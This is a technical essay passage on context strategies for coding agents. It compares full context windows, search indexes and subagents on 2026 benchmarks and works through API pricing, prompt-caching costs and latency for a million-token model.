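An agent given irrelevant files may try to repair code that has no fault. A larger window doesn't prevent this unless it also includes the right dependency. The agent may instead need a bug report from another project or the documentation of an outside service. According to *BeyondSWE* (2026), most tests of coding agents assume the project contains the main information needed, so their results give little idea of how often this assumption fails.

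### Tasks that reach across the whole project

Selecting only part of a project may work better for bug fixes than for some other tasks, which could depend on code anywhere in the project. For those tasks, it matters whether the model needs all the code at once or only a complete list of the relevant places, which a tool can provide.

*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) examined 609,000 changes in 100 Java projects. When programmers renamed several related things together, they typically changed five names in four files, but one change involved 919 names.

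In Apache Flink, a system for processing data streams, a programmer changed the concept "join hint" to "query hint". This meant renaming 24 classes, methods and variables and updating 39 files. A development environment's rename command updates every reference to one name, but renaming `JoinHintsResolver` doesn't also rename `capitalizeJoinHints`, which expresses the same concept. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed 6 of the 24 and updated only 4 of the 39 files.

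This task did not require all of Flink in the window. A text search for `joinHint` finds 585 places in 50 files, which take between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens when printed one line each. Deciding which to change is harder, because the programmer had left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints` alone so that other people's programs would keep working. Bellur and colleagues built a tool that searches the project, has the developer accept or reject suggestions, and turns the rejections into a rule. It renamed 19 of the 24. A text search would miss related names that share no word with the old one, but a model given the whole project might find them.

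**Moving to a new interface.** Suppose that `gross` in the online shop must also take a date, because tax rates change over time. In Java, the compiler's errors list the calls to repair, and the model reads enough code around each one to tell whether it needs the order date or the invoice date. In Python, an outdated call usually fails only when it runs, so the model relies more on search and tests to find the calls. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) warns that agents miss some of the places where a change must be applied.

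These changes can be very large. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) includes one that spans 244 files in NASA's flight software framework F′. If those files were as long as the relevant files in Qin and Xie's test, they would contain about 126,000 lines, or 1.3 to 3.1 million tokens, too many for a million-token window. If only 27 lines from each file were included, those lines would take up at most 165,000 tokens.

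Finding every place that needs changing doesn't guarantee success. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents had to move entire projects to a different language, framework or build system, and only 28 of 520 attempts passed all checks. Most failed attempts carried out the migration but changed how the program behaved. Some of those errors may come from distant code the agent hadn't read, but others are probably mistakes in code it had read.

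**Showing that no caller breaks a rule** requires checking every caller. In the shop, no code may sort the list that `prices()` returns, because sorting it rearranges the order itself. A code graph can list the callers, but one of them may pass the list to a helper method that sorts it. The check therefore has to follow the list from method to method, which an agent can do one path at a time.

Static analysis also misses some callers, as Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge of their own call graph. Putting all the code in the window includes those callers, but the model can still overlook one. Changing `prices()` to return a copy would be safer than either approach, since callers could then sort the list without changing the original.

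Some rules involve several callers together. For example, two parts of a program can block each other forever if one locks an order and then an invoice while the other locks them in reverse, even though each part looks correct alone. Even here, the model only has to compare the sequence of locks in each part, which a tool can collect.

Describing a project's architecture is the task that most favors reading all of the code, because no search term covers the whole architecture and no compiler reports what has been left out. An agent can still work in stages, as the one in *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) does to answer questions about whole projects without a prepared index. An agent could also describe each package and then combine the descriptions.

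Summaries work better here than for editing, since the result is itself a summary. But they may omit a pattern that looks unimportant in each package, such as three different ways of rounding prices. A model with all the code in its window could detect that pattern, if it can connect details that far apart. Neither *ContextBench* nor *Agent Retrieval Bench* includes tasks of this kind, so their figures don't measure how much code a good description needs.

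### Gold context in a million-token window

A current model with room for 872,000 tokens of input could hold the average gold context from *ContextBench* between 76 and 190 times. Even the complete files in Sam-Bodden's test would fill only 3% of that space. Ordinary fixes therefore need far less code than a million tokens can hold.

These sizes probably understate how much someone has to read to make the fix, because the annotators knew the answer and worked backwards from it. A programmer who has only the bug report must also read code that turns out to be irrelevant, which gold context excludes by design. *CORE-Bench* (2026) separates the code that a change must edit from other code, tests and documentation that help with it. It has 106,000 relevance labels for the broader category on 2,580 requests, or about 41 per request.

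Models' familiarity with well-known projects also makes finding the right code look easier than it may be in a private project. When *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed the familiar features of such projects in SWE-bench, the models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4%, and the agents took more steps, mostly to explore the project and locate the right code.

The window still leaves considerable room for this search. A model that had to read 20 times the average gold context to find the code would read 92,000 to 230,000 tokens in total. That would be too much for some older models but at most about a quarter of a current window.

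The stronger argument for a large window is that agents often never open the right file. If the whole project fits, no file is left out, although the model still has to notice the relevant lines. The average SWE-bench project would take between 4.4 and 11 million tokens, which is too many for a million-token window, so a tool or an agent still has to choose what to read.

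## Which approach does better on the same tasks, and at what cost

Researchers can learn whether unopened files or overlooked lines cause more failures only by giving the same tasks to agents, search tools and models with a full window. Few have done so, and which approach does best depends on the model, the type of task and how carefully each approach was set up. Costs are easier to compare because they can be calculated from published prices.

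### A full window against agents on bug fixes

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model would lose without tools for exploring a project. An agent has to explore an unknown website, but SWE-bench supplies the complete repository with each bug report, so they put the repository in the model's window and asked for a patch. They used the 500 issues from 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, and their main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a window of two million tokens.

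Even that window was too small for five of the 12 projects, which account for 394 of the 500 issues. (Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit in two million tokens, so these five are unusually large.) Removing comments, documentation, tests and files in other languages raised the share of issues whose code fit from 21% to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked files and folders by relevance using only the directory tree and the bug report, and a program added files in that order until the window was full. The window included the files that needed changing 98.8% of the time.

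The model was prompted to copy out the relevant code, reason step by step, and then write the change. It wrote eight patches for each issue, and a program chose one by running tests and checking which patch came up most often.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with two existing systems. Agentless finds the code, repairs it and tests the result in a fixed sequence, and it also produced eight patches. CodeAct, a coding agent from the open-source project OpenHands, was limited to 60 steps and one final patch. They also tried a mixed approach in which Gemini 1.5 Pro read the large input and picked six files, and a model then wrote the fix from those files alone.

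| Approach | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, or as much as fits | 38.0% | 50.8% | – |
| Fix written from six selected files | 39.2% | – | 48.6% |
| Agentless | 32.0% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% |

The full window beat Agentless and CodeAct with both Gemini models. Its lead over Agentless was six points (30 issues) with the older model and three points (15 issues) with the newer one. But the best result in the table came from an agent running on a stronger programming model with a much smaller window. Jiang and colleagues took CodeAct's results for the two newer models from published reports, so those runs may have had different settings.

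The low score of 18.8% is probably due more to poor setup than to a weakness of agents in general. When Jiang and colleagues first ran Agentless with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fixed only 11% of the issues because its programs could not parse the model's answers. After they adapted it, it fixed 32%. They don't describe adapting CodeAct in a similar way.

The budgets were unequal too. An issue cost $2.60 on average with a full window, $0.87 with CodeAct and $0.25 with Agentless, so the same money would have paid for about three CodeAct attempts. But extra attempts do not explain the whole lead. On 100 of the issues, chosen at random, Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed 32% with a full window even when no program chose among its patches.

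Other results suggest that the models struggled with so much text. Removing comments and documentation shortened the average input from about 2 million tokens to 1.4 million and raised the share of fixed issues from 27% to 32%. In prompts of a million tokens, the model fixed 32% of issues when the relevant files came first, 28% when they were in random positions and 26% when they came last. These differences are only four to six issues out of 100, but Maharaj and colleagues mostly found the end to be the best position, so the order of files is worth testing for each model.

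The long window also helped locate the files to change. When Gemini 1.5 Pro read the code and named six files, it made 75 location errors, compared with 88 for Agentless, which combined a model's suggestions with an embedding search. Pooling eight answers from Gemini reduced its errors to 62.

### An index against subagents on questions

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding code, neither of which loads the whole project. The study used 720 questions from the SWE-QA benchmark about 15 Python projects, ranging from about 13,000 lines to 861,000.

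In one design, an agent searched a prepared index of embeddings, looked up the directory structure and read files. In the other, a planning agent had no index and could pass the exploration to a subagent, as current coding tools often do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 70 counted as correct. Three software engineers checked 800 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched Claude's in 84% of cases.

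| Model | Correct with index | Correct with subagents | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |

The index did better with every model, averaging 65% to 46% overall. Much of that gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Without that model, the averages are 57% and 48%.

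The hand-off between the planner and the subagent caused 42% of the failures with subagents. Suppose the planner sends a subagent to find where an online shop rounds tax, and the subagent returns the pricing class but leaves out the checkout, which also rounds tax. The checkout code was never in the planner's window, so nothing there contradicts the answer. In 91% of the hand-off failures, the system still gave a fluent, confident answer.

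These failures make up 14% of all subagent runs. Even if all of them had produced correct answers, the subagent design would have reached about 61%, still slightly below the index. In 54% of the index's failures, the agent made an average of 12.6 tool calls without finding the right file. In another 17%, it opened the right file but misread it.

The study is weaker evidence against reading in stages than its headline figures suggest, because the index design was also an agent. It made between 3.5 and 11.4 tool calls per question, depending on the model, and read files almost as often as it searched. The experiment tested whether an agent should have an index or a subagent, but did not include an agent that searches the files itself without either. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also asked each question in a new session, so they could not measure a subagent's main benefit, which is keeping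 a long conversation uncluttered.

The index's lead shrank as projects grew, but on the largest project, the mathematics library SymPy, the index still scored 13.7 points higher. Subagents scored higher only on Django, by three points.

### Why the results differ

Neither study shows that one approach is best for code in general. In another comparison, the test of recursive language models, GPT-5 did much better when it read code in stages than when it had the whole input in its window. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite on bug fixes. Part of the reason is that some inputs in the recursive language model test did not fit in the window, whereas Jiang and colleagues removed files until the rest fit.

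The evidence on indexes conflicts in a similar way. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, SWE-Explore, found that agents exploring a repository located the lines needed for a patch better than conventional retrieval did. A bug report often contains an error message or a function name, which an agent can search for exactly. But a question about why the code is designed a certain way may share few words with the code, so an index that matches by meaning may be more useful. Qin and Xie's results suggest that the two methods complement each other, since the index and the agent often missed different files.

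The models' familiarity with the projects affects most of these results. *SWE-QA-Pro* reports that in earlier tests of repository questions, including SWE-QA, models given no code often scored almost as high as models that explored the repository. Twelve of the 15 projects in the index study are well-known ones from SWE-bench, so memory probably helped both designs and may have hidden some of the difference between them. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of project, which probably made it easier for the model to rank files by name.

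To reduce this effect, *SWE-QA-Pro* uses 260 questions about 26 little-known projects, chosen after discarding questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer well without the code. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points higher as an agent than when answering from memory. The agent had at most 25 turns and a window of only 32,000 tokens, so an agent does not need a large window to answer such questions.

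Keeping questions partly because Claude answered them poorly from memory widened that 13-point gap. Claude was also given no code when it answered from memory, so the comparison does not show how it would have done with a full context window.

Training also matters. *SWE-QA-Pro* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first on 1,000 recorded explorations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then with reinforcement learning on another 464 questions. The trained model beat the much stronger GPT-4o by 2.3 points. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro as an agent are therefore a poor guide to how models since trained for this work perform.

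Unequal spending could explain the result of one study but not the other. On bug fixes, the full window cost the most and did best with the Gemini models, so a larger budget for the agents might have changed the ranking. On repository questions, the subagents did worse despite costing more, so a smaller budget does not explain their result.

The newest model in these direct comparisons is Gemini 3 Flash. Some models released since then are much better at finding details among a million tokens, and agents have improved too, so we can't tell from these studies whether GPT-6.2 Astra would fix more bugs with a full window or as an agent.

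### The price of one question

TrustList gives these prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| | Requests up to 272,000 input tokens | Longer requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8 | $16 |
| Writing to the cache for 30 minutes | $10 | $20 |
| Writing to the cache for 12 hours | $20 | $40 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Output | $40 | $60 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page, confirms the basic rates for input, cached input and output, and lists the same rates for Amazon's and Microsoft's global services. OpenAI's price list shows the same doubling for the older GPT-6 Astra, from $10 to $20 for ordinary input.

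The higher rate applies to the whole request, not only to the tokens above the threshold. Input of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one more token raises the price to $4.35. A team whose project is slightly over the threshold can therefore halve the cost by leaving out a few files.

For a project of 900,000 tokens, or 36,000 to 90,000 lines, a single question costs:

900,000 × $16 / 1,000,000 = $14.40

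This leaves 22,000 tokens of the model's input limit for instructions and the question. A 2,000-token reply, including the model's reasoning, would add $0.12. The figures below exclude the cost of replies.

Now suppose an agent investigates the same question in 20 requests. Its history begins at 10,000 tokens and grows by 10,000 each time, to 200,000 in the last request. Because the agent sends the whole history every time, the requests add up to 2.1 million input tokens:

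10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100,000

Without caching, this costs $16.80, more than loading the whole project once. With caching, the model processes each new stretch of history once and then reads it from the cache. The agent writes 200,000 tokens to the cache for $2.00 and reads 1.9 million from it for $0.76, a total of $2.76. Twenty replies of 1,000 tokens would add $0.80, so output makes up a larger share of the cost here than with the full window.

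An easier task costs much less. The invoice repair described earlier took 14 requests with about 270,000 input tokens in total, which cost $0.41 with caching.

A search tool that selects code once needs only one request. With 20,000 tokens of code, roughly two to four times the average gold context in *ContextBench*, that request costs $0.16 without caching. The tool also needs an index, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues paid less than a dollar to index all 15 of their projects.

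For a single question, the search tool is therefore the cheapest approach, followed by the agent and then the full window. The choice of model can affect the cost as much as the choice of approach. GPT-6 Luna, which also has a window of about a million tokens, costs $0.20 per million tokens for long requests. Sending it all 900,000 tokens costs $0.18, almost the same as sending 20,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra. A team has to weigh giving selected code to a stronger model against giving the whole project to a weaker one.

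The comparison should also include the cost of failed attempts. A wrong answer that wastes an hour of a programmer's time costs more than any of these requests, but the studies do not show that spending the extra $14 for a full window would reliably prevent one.

### Later questions about the same code

Prompt caching saves the key-value cache for the start of a request, so that later requests with the same start can reuse it. OpenAI turns caching on by default. Because writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, the first question about the 900,000-token project costs $18.00 by default and $14.40 if the developer turns caching off. Each later question costs only $0.72:

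cost of N questions = $18.00 + $0.72 × (N − 1)

Ten questions cost $24.48 with caching, or $2.45 each, compared with $144.00 without it. A hundred cost $89.28 with caching, or $0.89 each. These figures exclude the cost of the short questions. They hold if each question follows within 30 minutes of the last, because every read keeps the cached text available for at least that long.

For longer gaps, a developer can pay $36.00 to keep the project in the cache for 12 hours. This is worthwhile if they would otherwise write the project to the cache three or more times in that period.

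With caching, a full window costs less than long investigations by an agent once there are enough questions. If the agent starts a new $2.76 session for each question, the full window is cheaper from the ninth question onward.

Rereading the saved project never becomes cheaper than sending a small selection, no matter how many questions follow. Each reread costs $0.72, which is also the price of sending 90,000 tokens without caching, as long as the request stays below the 272,000-token threshold. Selections under 90,000 tokens therefore cost less than a reread, as do short agent tasks like the invoice repair.

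A mistake in the layout of a request can cancel the saving from caching. By default, GPT-6.2 Astra caches text up to the end of a message. If a developer puts the whole project and a question in one message, then asks something else in a new conversation, the cached text no longer matches because it ends with the old question. To avoid this, the developer has to mark the end of the project code as a point where the cached text may end. A follow-up in the same conversation doesn't have this problem, since the new question comes after the cached text.

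Cached tokens also count in full toward OpenAI's limit on tokens per minute. Several programmers who each send 900,000 tokens can therefore reach the limit even if nearly all of their input comes from the cache.

### What happens when the code changes

A cached prefix must match exactly from the beginning. Changing one character in a file invalidates the cache from that point on, because the keys and values of all later tokens depend on the text before them.

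Suppose a programmer changes `PriceCalculator.java`, which is in the middle of the 900,000 tokens. If the only cache mark is at the end of the project, the next request writes the whole text to the cache again, for $18.00. With another mark just before the changed file, the request reads the first 450,000 tokens from the cache for $0.36 and writes the other 450,000 for $9.00.

It is better to put the files that change most often at the end of the prompt. If the change falls within the last 100,000 tokens and there is a cache breakpoint just before them, the next question costs $2.64. OpenAI allows four cache writes per request, which is enough to cache stable libraries, older code and current work separately.

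The developer could also leave the saved text unchanged and add the new version of the file after it. This costs only about $0.75 for a file of 1,400 tokens. But the window then contains two versions of the pricing class, and the model may use the wrong one. The 900,000 tokens already in place also leave little room for more files within the input limit.

An agent's cache survives edits more easily because each change is added to the end of the history and the earlier part stays the same. Compaction replaces that history, so the cache no longer matches, but writing a new history of 20,000 tokens costs only $0.20, and later requests are shorter.

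The table compares input costs for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cheaper caching setting in each case and a new agent session for every question.

| Approach | One question | Ten in a row | Ten, with an edit before each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, 900,000 tokens | $14.40 | $24.48 | $41.76 to $144.00 |
| Agent, 20 requests per question | $2.76 | $27.60 | $27.60 |
| Agent, 14 short requests per question | $0.41 | $4.11 | $4.11 |
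| Search tool, 20,000 tokens per question | $0.16 | $1.60 | $1.60, plus index updates |

The lower figure for the whole project applies if every edit falls within the last 100,000 tokens, and the upper one applies if an edit near the start makes caching useless each time.

For a project that changes only overnight, the edits add almost nothing to the cost, because the cache would usually have expired by morning anyway. A team that asks ten questions in one session each day pays about $24.48 a day for the full window. Edits between questions are more expensive, and they are common because programmers often ask about code while changing it. A search tool or an agent is cheaper for a project edited this way.

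Jiang and colleagues ran into the same problem with their bug fixes. They estimated that caching would lower the cost per issue from $2.60 to about $0.73, slightly less than CodeAct's. But they could not count on that saving, because many issues from the same project start from slightly different versions of its code.

An index also has to be kept up to date as the code changes. Updating the embeddings of a few files takes very little compute, but someone has to run the software that detects changes and replaces old entries. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested on fixed snapshots of each project, which they acknowledge is the most favourable condition for an index.

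### Waiting time

With a full window, the main delay comes before the first word of the reply, while the model reads the project (about 10 seconds for a million tokens with SubQ Savant). Caching shortens this delay for later questions, and OpenAI lets developers prepare the cache in advance. A programming tool could cache the project when the programmer opens it, so even the first question gets a quick answer.

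An agent has to wait for the result of each step before it can choose the next one. Twenty requests of five seconds each would take 100 seconds, plus the time to run tests. A model with a full window avoids those steps, but without tools it can't run the tests, so the programmer or another program has to run them afterwards.

Neither an index nor subagents was consistently faster. In the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, the median time per question across four models ranged from 42 to 400 seconds with the index and from 105 to 262 seconds with subagents. Subagents were faster with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and slower with the other two. The researchers warn that a few very slow runs and the computers they used affected these times.

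Developers can also pay less if they are willing to wait. TrustList lists a batch service at half the standard price, which would lower the cost of one question about the whole project from $14.40 to $7.20. A trial service costs 40% less than the standard rate but may take up to eight hours to respond. Fast mode doubles the standard cost to $28.80.

Slow, cheap processing suits a single request that fills the window better than it suits an agent. A team could send its whole project in the evening, ask the model to look for inconsistent rounding rules, and read the answer the next morning. An agent that needed 20 requests in sequence, each delayed by up to eight hours, could take almost a week.
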